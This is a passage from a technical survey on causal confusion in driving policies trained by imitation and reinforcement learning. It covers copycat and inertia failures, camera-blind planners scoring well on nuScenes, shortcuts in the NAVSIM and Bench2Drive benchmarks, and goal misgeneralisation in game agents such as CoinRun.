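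De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. Memorising the training data would have made held-out prediction worse, but adding the past positions improved it. When Wang and colleagues added a road map instead, the distance between interventions also fell, but prediction got slightly worse, so the map must have harmed driving in some other way.

### Copying one's own last action

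A single camera frame doesn't show how fast the car in front is moving, so developers often give a driving policy several frames. Together, these frames also show what the driver has just been doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action would never leave the junction, but it scores almost perfectly because it gets only one frame wrong, the one in which the driver switches from brake to throttle.

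Wen and colleagues expect this copycat problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the input reveals the previous one. They tested this on six simulated robots, using policies that received joint positions from the last two frames but no speeds. They also trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitating policy was easier to predict than the expert. For the Hopper robot, the network's squared error was 0.0011 for the policy and 0.0086 for the expert. The more predictable a policy was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement when it should have bent, and some policies for a running robot never started moving.

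Even so, the second frame raised the average reward in five of the six tasks. In the running task, the reward rose from −38 to 820, while the expert scored 1,336. The history contained information that the policy needed as well as the trace that misled it, so discarding it all is often a poor solution.

### The car that stays stopped

A policy that receives no history can also get stuck if it knows its own speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA with one camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn left at the next junction". A policy needs the speed to tell whether to speed up or slow down. But in the recordings, a stopped car is nearly always still stopped a moment later. Training can therefore link low speed with not accelerating, so the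 policy has trouble starting again after a stop. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. A similar dependence on the car's own motion lets some planners score well on recorded drives even when their camera images are blank.

The researchers counted a failed drive as a case of inertia if the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours. Most of the best results came from only 10 hours of data. Longer recordings add many ordinary minutes, including time spent waiting, but few new kinds of situation, so the correlation between standing still and staying still did not weaken.

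Chance in training also affects how a policy drives. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same 10 hours of driving, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. One policy collided with other vehicles more often, while the other completed more drives but often stopped even when there was no danger.

Their remedy is to train the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as a second task. The image-processing part of the network must then pick up visual cues, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, which the policy can use alongside the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty roads, from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, although some cars still failed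 to restart.

### Switching features off

Finding the causes from recordings alone would be safest, since nobody would have to let a bad policy drive. One standard test checks whether a feature still carries any information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, with the previous action planted as an extra feature. The two real causes had 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information left, and the previous action had 0.027, so none of the three looked like a cause. In this task the past determines the present state almost completely, so the present state adds almost no information.

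They therefore turned to experiments. They train one network on inputs with randomly chosen features switched off. A list G contains a one for each feature that is on and a zero for each that is off, and the network receives this list too:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here ⊙ multiplies each feature by its one or zero, so one network contains a separate policy for every possible set of causes. With 30 features, there are about a billion sets, so the method runs a limited number of episodes with different sets and records the total reward of each episode. It then uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the reward, and keeps the features that increase it.

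On MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the right causes and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. On Pong, the early version of the paper reports that 1,000 episodes raised the score from −4.0 to 11.6, close to the 12.3 that the same kind of policy achieved without the digit. On Enduro, the method recovered only about half of the lost reward.

For a car, the main drawback is that identifying policies that brake for the wrong reasons requires letting them drive, which in practice means using a simulator. Somebody must also define the reward, and the method needs separate features, whereas a camera supplies pixels. For Pong, the researchers used another network to compress each frame into 30 numbers, which by itself reduced performance somewhat. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's features together, the result got worse. The survey *Causal Machine Learning*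 (2022) adds that the method assumes the recordings contain everything the expert could observe.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the system's starting state. Their method needs neither a reward nor an expert to answer questions, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never removes a feature that influences the expert. It also requires separate features, and they test it on two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a simple arm.

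### Asking the expert again

Another way to break the correlation is to collect data while the policy is in control. In DAgger, the policy acts, an expert labels the situations it encounters with the right action, and training continues on the enlarged data set. For example, a policy that relies on the dashboard light might approach a pedestrian without braking. The expert labels this situation "brake" even though the light is off, and with enough such examples, the light becomes a bad predictor of braking.

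Wen and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with 1,000 expert answers, and it earned a reward of 2,170. Ordinary imitation with history earned 592, and the expert earned 2,428. A simulated humanoid earned only 812 after 500,000 answers, while its expert earned 4,963. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match a policy that had never received the previous action.

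Their own method can also use an expert instead of a reward. It asks the expert about the situations in which policies with different features switched off disagree most, and so needs far fewer answers. But this version did not work on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of success. Both methods are also harder to use with human drivers, because the most informative situations are those in which the policy is about to make a mistake, and these may be too dangerous to create on a real road.

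### Hiding the past

If developers already suspect that the history is the problem, they can sometimes hide it during training, so that the policy can't always rely on it. This method, called dropout, has had mixed results. De Haan and colleagues randomly hid any of the input features, not just the added action. This helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but on only one of the three Atari games, UpNDown. When Wen and colleagues applied dropout to whole past observations, it did worse than ordinary imitation with history in five of their six tasks, because dropout removes the useful part of the history along with the trace of the last action.

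Wen and colleagues wanted to remove only the trace. In their method, one part of the policy, the encoder, turns the observations into a summary eₜ, from which another part computes the action. A rival network tries to recover the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the summary, and training adjusts the encoder to make this difficult. The last and the next action have much in common, though, so erasing everything about the last one would also erase what the policy needs for the next. The researchers therefore give the rival the right next action aₜ as well. Training then pushes up

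H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ),

the uncertainty about the last action that remains when both the summary and the next action are known. The encoder gains nothing by hiding information that the next action would reveal anyway. A further penalty limits how much information the summary can hold in total.

The full method raised the reward from 592 to 1,296 for the walking robot and from 293 to 1,086 for the Hopper, without any new demonstrations or expert answers. It did about as well as DAgger with 100 expert answers. In one comparison on the Hopper, a version without the extra penalty earned more than twice the reward of ordinary imitation despite having more than ten times the held-out prediction error, so choosing between the two by that error would have picked the worse one.

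This remedy works only if someone knows beforehand which nuisance to remove. Wen and colleagues also report that the gains were not yet significant when the input was images, the case that matters for cars, rather than joint positions.

### Recording where the driver looks

A driver's eyes give some indication of what the driver is responding to. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's gaze with an eye tracker while they played 15 Atari games and drove in CARLA. From the gaze points they make a soft mask for each frame, which is bright where the person looked at that moment or shortly before or after. They then add a term to the training objective:

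total error = imitation error + λ · (difference between the gaze mask and the network's activity map)

The activity map shows where in the image the network's last image-processing layer responds most strongly, and λ sets the weight given to the gaze. Once trained, the policy runs without an eye tracker.

The method assumes that irrelevant features do not affect where the expert looks, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people get distracted. They prove that, under this assumption, a policy would be immune to such features if one could reconstruct the network's whole internal summary from the gaze alone. They do not want such a policy, because its summary would contain little information beyond where to look. The real network keeps more information, so the proof motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

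They tested GABRIL on games with the previous action displayed on the screen. On average, it scored 27.1 per cent better than ordinary imitation. The best competing method, which uses the gaze to choose which parts of the network's activity to drop out, scored 17.9 per cent better, and the two combined scored 32.7 per cent better. In CARLA, the driving score improved by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The larger figures in the paper's summary, 179 and 76 per cent, compare GABRIL's improvement with that of other methods.

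Gaze helps with a distraction confined to one part of the image, such as a digit in the corner or a light on the dashboard, because the expert doesn't look there. But the last action leaves its trace in how the whole scene moves from frame to frame, including the parts the driver is watching. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accordingly say they did not design GABRIL for the copycat problem. Eye tracking is also harder outside the laboratory, though in two of the games the method still worked reasonably well when only a fifth of the demonstrations had gaze data.

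### Adjusting for the scene

Sometimes one can calculate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Let s be some feature of the scene, y the action and z a confounder that influences both. The backdoor formula, named after the indirect path from s back through z to y, is

p(y | do(s)) = Σ_z p(y | s, z) · p(z)

An ordinary conditional probability has almost the same form:

p(y | s) = Σ_z p(y | s, z) · p(z | s)

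The only difference is that the backdoor formula weights each kind of scene by how common it is overall, rather than by how common it is when s occurs.

Take s to be braking by the car ahead, and let z be whether there is a junction. Suppose that 20 per cent of frames show a junction, and that the car ahead brakes in 40 per cent of those frames and in 10 per cent of the others. Half of all the frames in which it brakes are then at junctions. If our driver responds by braking 90 per cent of the time at junctions and 50 per cent of the time elsewhere, the recording gives

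p(y | s) = 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.70

p(y | do(s)) = 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.58

The difference of 0.12 comes from the junctions, where the driver has other reasons to slow down.

The formula is correct only if z is fully measured, includes every confounder between s and y, contains no effects of s, and occurs in the data in every combination with s that the calculation needs. If the driver slowed down because of a siren that the car didn't record, reweighting the recorded scenes can't remove the siren's influence, and the recordings alone can't show that anything is missing. Shao (2025) explains in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that hidden confounders require additional assumptions. One option is to use an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the action. In Shao's example, airline ticket prices and sales both rise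 in the holidays, so sales records may suggest that high prices attract customers. Fuel costs change the price without changing how many people want to travel, so they can help separate the effect of price from that of holiday demand. A suitable instrument is much less obvious in a driving log.

Recent driving planners use these ideas in different ways. *CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the do-notation to define the path a car would take with no other road users, and separately learns how the driver departs from that path. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to apply the backdoor formula itself to an existing planner, VAD, with the general context of the scene as the confounder.

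Nobody has labelled that context, so Tang and colleagues build a substitute. They run a trained VAD over all the training data, collect its internal descriptions of objects, map elements and moving road users, and group them into 10, 3 and 6 clusters respectively. The centre of each cluster represents a typical context. They then train a new network that estimates the part of each description that the typical contexts can account for and subtracts a learned amount of that part.

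Tang and colleagues describe this as an approximation to backdoor adjustment, not a proof that the network has found causal effects. It assumes that the influence of context is additive and that the clusters capture the confounders, but a cluster might equally capture something the driver actually responds to. The network also learns how much to subtract by training on the same objective as VAD, which can't distinguish a cause from something that reliably occurs alongside it.

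On nuScenes, a collection of real recorded drives, the average error of the planned path fell from 0.74 metres with a small version of VAD to 0.54 metres, and the share of plans that led to a collision fell from 0.44 to 0.11 per cent. The extra computation added 6 milliseconds to the 179 already needed for each frame. The planner also performed better when the researchers added noise to its internal descriptions of other road users, a test similar to one used for the trajectory predictor CADET. These were open-loop tests, in which a policy that exploits the car's own motion can do well. In a closed-loop simulator, the share of successful drives rose from 14.2 to 19.4 per cent, while DriveMoE, a planner without this adjustment, reached 48.6 per cent.

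Tang and colleagues also tested how much the planner relied on the car's own speed by setting the speed input to zero. The path error rose to 6.94 metres for VAD and 4.80 metres for CausalVAD. Each is about nine times that planner's normal error, so in relative terms the adjustment hardly reduced the dependence. The difference was clearer with a false reading of 100 metres per second, which gave errors of 18.31 metres for VAD and 6.01 metres for CausalVAD. It is unclear what this test changed, because according to the paper's appendix the small VAD receives no ego status, meaning no reading of the car's own speed, acceleration or turning rate.

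## Planning tests that a car can pass without looking

The path errors above for VAD and CausalVAD come from open-loop tests on nuScenes, long the usual data set for comparing end-to-end planners. In 2023, two research groups found that a small network with no camera input could do about as well in these tests as a complete driving system.

### How the scores work

nuScenes contains about 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each, mainly from Boston and Singapore. At a given moment in a scene, the planner outputs six points, the places where the car should be after 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 seconds. Write p̂ₖ for the k-th planned point and pₖ for the place where the human driver actually was. The path error over the first K points is the average distance between the two, in metres:

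path error = (1/K) Σₖ ‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖

Researchers usually calculate it for one, two and three seconds and report the average of the three.

To calculate the collision rate, a program places a car-sized box at each planned point and checks whether it overlaps another road user in the recording. Under the older definition, a plan that hits a pedestrian at one of its six points counts as a sixth of a collision. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) counts it as a whole collision. The paper also adds a kerb-crossing rate, the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, because neither of the usual scores penalises a car for leaving the road.

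Li and colleagues found that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where keeping the same speed and direction is nearly always close to what the human did. A rule that does only this had an average path error of 0.83 metres. Without ego status, VAD had an error of 1.25 metres and UniAD, another well-known planner, 1.03 metres, although both had cameras all round the car. However, the rule crossed the kerb in 8.62 per cent of cases, compared with 3.82 per cent for VAD and 1.93 per cent for UniAD.

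The planners also receive a command to go left, right or straight on. In nuScenes, researchers derive this command from the recording. If the human driver ends up more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds, the command is "turn left", so the input already contains part of the answer.

### A planner with 21 inputs

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes AD-MLP, a network that receives 21 numbers and no camera or lidar data. Twelve of the numbers give the car's position and heading in four past frames, six give its velocity and acceleration, including turning, and three encode the command. AD-MLP's average path error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD. Its planned paths collided slightly more often, in 0.19 per cent of cases against 0.14, but the difference is only two or three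 samples out of 4,819.

Zhai and colleagues added the inputs one at a time. With past positions alone, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. They are criticising the test, and they call AD-MLP an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

Li and colleagues objected that the past positions came from a human driver, whereas a planner in control of the car would have only the positions from its own driving. They removed the human driver's positions and kept the ego status and the command. The path error was 0.35 metres and the collision rate, by their stricter count, was 0.37 per cent, compared with 0.37 metres and 0.33 per cent for VAD with ego status.

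### Blanking the cameras

Since a network without cameras does as well as VAD, it is unclear what VAD uses its cameras for. Li and colleagues took the trained version of VAD that receives ego status and altered either the images or the speed reading. The detection score in the table measures how well VAD finds the objects around the car.

| Change to the input | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Kerb-crossing rate (%) | Detection score |
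|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 |
| Fog in the images | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.78 | 34.3 |
| Rain in the images | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 | 29.1 |
| All images blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 45.5 |
| Speed reading 1.5 times too high | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 | 45.5 |
| Speed reading zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 | 45.5 |

When given blank images, VAD detected nothing, yet its planned path was only nine centimetres worse on average. Halving the speed reading did not affect detection but made the path more than eight times worse.

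The cameras did help somewhat. Blanking them raised the collision rate by about two thirds and the kerb-crossing rate by half. Over the full three seconds, the number of plans with a collision rose from about 34 to about 62 of the 5,119 tested. A few dozen extra collisions hardly change an average distance dominated by easy straight driving. The kerb-crossing rate can also mislead. It was lowest with a speed reading of zero, because VAD then planned to stand almost still, which kept it from crossing kerbs.

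Fog and rain barely changed the path VAD planned, and the collision rate even fell a little. The results with blank images suggest that fog does little harm because the planner hardly uses its cameras. Someone who had tested only with fog and rain could have concluded instead that VAD copes well with bad weather. A plan can stay the same under noise because the network still recognises the scene, or because the plan never depended on the scene. To tell which, a tester also has to make changes that ought to alter the plan, such as removing the image or putting a pedestrian in the car's path.

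As a control, Li and colleagues blanked the cameras of a VAD model trained without ego status. The path error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 metres and the collision rate from 1.09 to 7.63 per cent. So the same design can learn to depend on its cameras, but training does little to make it do so when the speed reading already gives a good score.

The control also shows that an average can be misleading. The overall kerb-crossing rate stayed at 3.8 per cent, even though the rate in turns nearly doubled, from 9.13 to 17.6 per cent. On straight roads, the blinded planner drove cautiously ahead and crossed fewer kerbs than before. Since 87 per cent of the test samples were straight, the two changes cancelled out.

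### Is the planner at fault, or the test?

Speed is a legitimate input. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour cannot stop or turn sharply within half a second, so its current speed does much to determine where it will be shortly afterwards. Li and colleagues say they do not oppose using ego status.

For the same reason, a planner should respond to a changed speed reading, so the 3.19 metres are not in themselves a sign of a fault. But readings 50% too low and 50% too high produced the same error, and a reading of zero produced almost exactly twice that error, as one would expect from a planner that roughly multiplies the reported speed by the time. VAD also receives earlier images, which showed the car's true speed, but they did little to correct the false reading.

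The test is partly at fault, because it can give a planner a worse score for learning to recognise the road. When Li and colleagues trained their own simple planner to recognise the road layout as well, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent. Its rate on straight roads rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent, and the test included so many straight roads that the overall score got worse. The usual scores can also hide a planner's faults. UniAD has an optional last step that moves the planned path away from other road users. This step lowered the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised the kerb-crossing rate from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent. A developer who looked only at the usual scores, which leave out kerb crossings, would have kept it.

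An open-loop test can catch a blind planner if the driving is varied enough that carrying on as before is often wrong. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing junctions in the CARLA simulator from roadside camera recordings. In an open-loop test on this material, the blind planner AD-MLP had a path error of 8.36 metres, against 0.89 for VAD and 1.08 for UniAD. The test still wrongly ranked VAD ahead of UniAD. When the systems controlled the car, UniAD completed 47 per cent of the drives successfully, VAD 35 per cent and AD-MLP 1 per cent.

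### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Researchers have since moved much of their testing to other benchmarks, but new papers such as *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) still report nuScenes path errors and collision rates.

One of the newer benchmarks, *NAVSIM* (2024), lies between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a plan for four seconds. A simulator then drives the car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The original score for each scene is

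score = NC · DAC · (5 · progress + 5 · time margin + 2 · comfort) / 12

NC is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is zero if it leaves the drivable area, so either mistake makes the whole score zero. The time margin gets either full marks or none, depending on whether the car ever comes too close to a collision. A safe, smooth plan that makes 80 per cent of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 92 on the usual 100-point scale.

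The choice of scenes matters as much as the scoring formula. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79, and human drivers scored 91. The developers removed scenes in which this rule scored above 80, along with scenes in which the human scored below 80, often because of labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, the rule scored about 21 and the humans about 95. A blind network given only ego status and a command scored 65.6, while TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, scored 84.0. Training TransFuser without speed and acceleration lowered its score by only 1.5 to 2.6 points, so it evidently got most of the information it needed from its sensors.

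Scores have risen quickly. A second version of NAVSIM adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. On its standard test set, the planner *OSWAM* (2026) scored 90.3, the same as the human drivers. Equal scores don't mean that the planner drives like a human, because it still makes only a single four-second plan, and the humans lose points when NAVSIM compares their progress with that of a rule-based program that is given the location of everything. A harder test set adds simulated follow-up scenes. As *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) explains, it multiplies the score for each real scene by the average score in the follow-up scenes, which are weighted according to their distance from the end of the plan. A plan that leaves the car in an awkward position can therefore lose points for what happens next.

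Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop test. The planner drives 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around a difficult situation, and the other traffic reacts to what the planner does. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60.

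Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues ran several planners through all 220 routes themselves for *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). The AD-MLP figures in this table come from *iPad* (2025), a paper on another planner.

| Planner | Driving score | Successful routes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | 18.05 | 0 |
| UniAD | 37.58 | 11.0 |
| VAD | 46.18 | 17.9 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.17 | 70.0 |
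| SimLingo | 87.68 | 71.2 |
| TFv6 | 94.47 | 85.9 |

AD-MLP, which had beaten VAD on nuScenes, did not complete any route successfully. It had no information about what was in front of it, and the past positions in its input now came from its own driving, so each error affected the next plan.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results to see which simpler tests predict the Bench2Drive score. For path error, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, although the values they list give about −0.14. Neither correlation is strong enough to distinguish from chance. UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven but the second-lowest driving score. For the original NAVSIM score, the correlation was 0.90, which is strong, but the sample was only eight planners, and they also differed in their sensors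 and training data. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision record of the eight on NAVSIM but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which lowers the score much more over a whole route than in a four-second test.

### Keeping the speed reading out of perception

Some researchers blame the design of the planners as well as the data. Li and colleagues had noticed that ego status enters UniAD and VAD by two routes. Developers usually mention the first, which goes directly into the planning module. The second goes into the part of the network that turns camera images into an overhead view, and is easy to overlook. Removing ego status from the second route hardly affected object detection but raised VAD's path error from 0.72 to 1.25 metres. This route may also explain why a false speed reading disrupted the small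 VAD in the CausalVAD experiments, even though that model supposedly received no ego status.

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) blocks that route in one of the two branches of a new planner, AdaptiveAD. That branch builds its overhead view without ego status and plans from the scene. The other branch uses ego status and plans mainly from the car's own motion. Another module combines the two, starting from a summary of the scene, so that it can give the scene more weight when the situation requires it.

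The researchers repeated the false-speed test on AdaptiveAD and on their own retrained copy of VAD:

| Speed reading | VAD, path error (m) | AdaptiveAD, path error (m) | VAD, Bench2Drive score | AdaptiveAD, Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 | 0.47 | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Halved | 3.05 | 2.41 | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| Zero | 5.54 | 4.08 | 14.63 | 19.91 |
| 100 metres per second | 14.93 | 5.06 | 6.14 | 9.42 |

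Tang, Feng and colleagues conclude that AdaptiveAD relies much less on ego status, but the table only partly supports this. AdaptiveAD does better in every row, but it also does better before the speed reading is changed. Halving the speed reading multiplied the path error by about five for both planners, and setting it to zero lowered both Bench2Drive scores by nearly 30 points. The amount by which the planners worsen differs clearly only at an absurd reading of 100 metres per second, and then mainly in path error. AdaptiveAD's lower path error in turns, 0.63 metres against 0.91, is better evidence that it makes more use of the scene.

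### Shortcuts that survive a closed-loop test

Closed-loop tests expose planners that only continue their previous motion, but they can also contain shortcuts. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several in Bench2Drive.

The test directs the planner by giving it a target point further along the route. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues programmed a car to ignore all its sensors, drive at a constant five metres per second and steer towards this point. It scored 48.57 on a commonly used subset of ten routes, compared with 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD.

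UniAD's score depended heavily on the test software. Bench2Drive's standard controller converts a planned path into steering, but under certain conditions it discards the planner's steering and aims for the target point instead. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of frames. When the researchers switched this behaviour off, UniAD's score fell to 19.76 and it no longer completed any route successfully, while VAD's score hardly changed. They also noticed that UniAD perceived the scene well but made little use of that information when planning.

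A car could even raise its comfort score by getting stuck. The score divided each drive into one-second pieces and counted the comfortable ones, and every second the car stood still counted as comfortable. Across eight planners, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97.

The best recent planners score so far above the sensor-blind car that they must be responding to the traffic. But they may still steer by the target point rather than the lane, as earlier research cited by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found in planners trained with such points. A normal run cannot reveal this because the point always lies on the correct route. A tester would have to move the point off the road and see whether the car follows it.

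## Accidental correlations in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning policy both trains and runs in a closed loop, so it gains much less from copying past actions than a policy trained by imitation does. But it can still learn to follow anything that reliably accompanied reward during training.

### What trial and error repairs

A driving policy that always repeats its last action, and so stays stopped at a red light after it turns green, scores almost perfectly in imitation learning. In reinforcement learning with a reward of one point per metre, it earns nothing after it stops. Any variation that releases the brake at green earns more, so training makes that variation more likely.

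The dashboard light also stops being a useful cue, because a policy that waits for it before braking hits the pedestrian and loses a thousand points.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, adds that a recording shows only one of several acceptable actions in each scene, while a policy trained in a closed loop can try others and learn to recover from its own errors.

The correlations a driving policy learns depend on what happens in its training drives. If a simulator always places a queue of cars at red lights, no amount of training in it will teach the policy to stop for the signal rather than the cars' brake lights.

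### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents (policies that act in a game or simulator) handle new levels. A character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates a practically endless supply of levels.

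Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels that always had a coin at the far right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Running to the right had always led to the coin in training, and it is apparently easier to learn than looking for a coin. The training levels varied in other ways, but that did not teach the agents to look for the coin.

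A success rate can hide an agent's reliance on an accidental correlation. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. But an agent often touches the coin in passing, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it was good at staying alive and not getting stuck.

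A little variation in training can be enough to break an accidental correlation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. An agent that only ran right would lose at most 2 per cent of its reward in this training, yet that small loss changed what the agents learned. Randomising more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

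Agents needed more varied training in a maze game than in the coin game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to the corner after they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in increasingly large areas around the corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a reliable guide to the cheese in training. The coin results therefore do not give a general rule for how much variation is enough.

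In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. When the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Colour mattered more than shape, as it did for the robot arms that reached for a blue star instead of a cup.

A shortcut can also be a step that helped the agent earn rewards during training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which each chest needed a key and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

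These agents had two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate rose towards the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers made the wall at the end passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right while the critic had learned to value the wall, so someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

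### Incompetence and the wrong goal

A policy can fail in a new situation because its skills break down, as they did for the Humvee that swerved when the roadside grass disappeared. The CoinRun agent kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. "Goal" here means that the agent acts as if it were maximising some other reward, and implies nothing about its intentions.

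To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The term p_agent is the probability of the path if the policy is pursuing some goal R, averaged over all candidate goals. The term p_device is the probability of the path if the policy follows some fixed rule d that has no goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the policy earns little reward in the new situation and p_agent is larger than p_device.

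Langosco and colleagues tested this definition in a small grid world. One policy went efficiently to where the target had been in training, and they calculated a probability of over 99.9 per cent that it was pursuing a goal. Another had memorised a sequence of moves and wandered at random when its starting point changed, and its probability was 7 per cent. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments. It is much harder for a car, since nobody can list every goal that its driving might serve.

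They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent can do more in pursuit of the wrong goal. An incompetent car is dangerous at speed, but it tends to show that something is wrong by weaving or braking for no reason. A car that has learned to stop for brake lights instead of red lights may drive smoothly until it reaches an empty junction and runs the red light.

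### Scoreboards and clouds

In a video game, the screen often shows how far the player has got. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 others. As the character advanced, an on-screen timer ran and the clouds and background textures moved backwards. An agent could use these changes to tell which obstacle was coming next.

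Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the target reward of 5,000 on the training levels. They then trained agents on the full picture with the scoreboard blacked out. This raised the average reward on unseen levels by about a tenth, from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Results typically varied by about 40 between training runs.

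Song and colleagues use a simple model to show why training cannot be relied on to ignore such features. Let s be the true state, and let the right action be P·s, where P is a fixed matrix. The agent observes the state twice, in two scrambled forms:

o = (W·s, V·s)

The matrix W is the same in every level, like the appearance of the character and the monsters. The matrix V differs from level to level, like the background. Both scramble the state without losing information, so multiplying by the transpose, Wᵀ or Vᵀ, recovers it. With a single training level, every policy of the form

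action = α · P·Wᵀ·(W·s) + (1 − α) · P·Vᵀ·(V·s)

gives the right action, because each product recovers s and the two shares add up to P·s. The reward is the same for any α. In a new level with a different V, the second term no longer recovers the state, and only the policy with α = 1 still works. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that ordinary training from a random start cannot remove the background term. In their experiments, the loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of background inputs, and adding layers to the network reduced it.

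An agent's own habits can also create accidental correlations, a problem *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding. For example, a delivery robot that has settled on one route through a building might always reach the lift after 40 seconds, so elapsed time predicts its arrival there as well as the camera does. The correlation exists only because the robot repeats the same route, and it no longer holds when a closed door forces a detour. In imitation learning, by contrast, such correlations come from the human driver's habits.

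### Rewards learned from comparisons

In all these experiments, the reward was correct. For many tasks, such as feeding a patient gently, nobody can write down a good formula for it. Developers can instead show people pairs of attempts, ask which is better, and train a second network to predict the answers. That network's output r̂ then serves as the reward. The usual model for the probability that attempt B beats attempt A is

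p(B beats A) = exp(r̂(B)) / (exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B)))

where r̂ of an attempt is the sum over all its steps. Any feature that usually accompanies the better attempts can now get into the reward itself.

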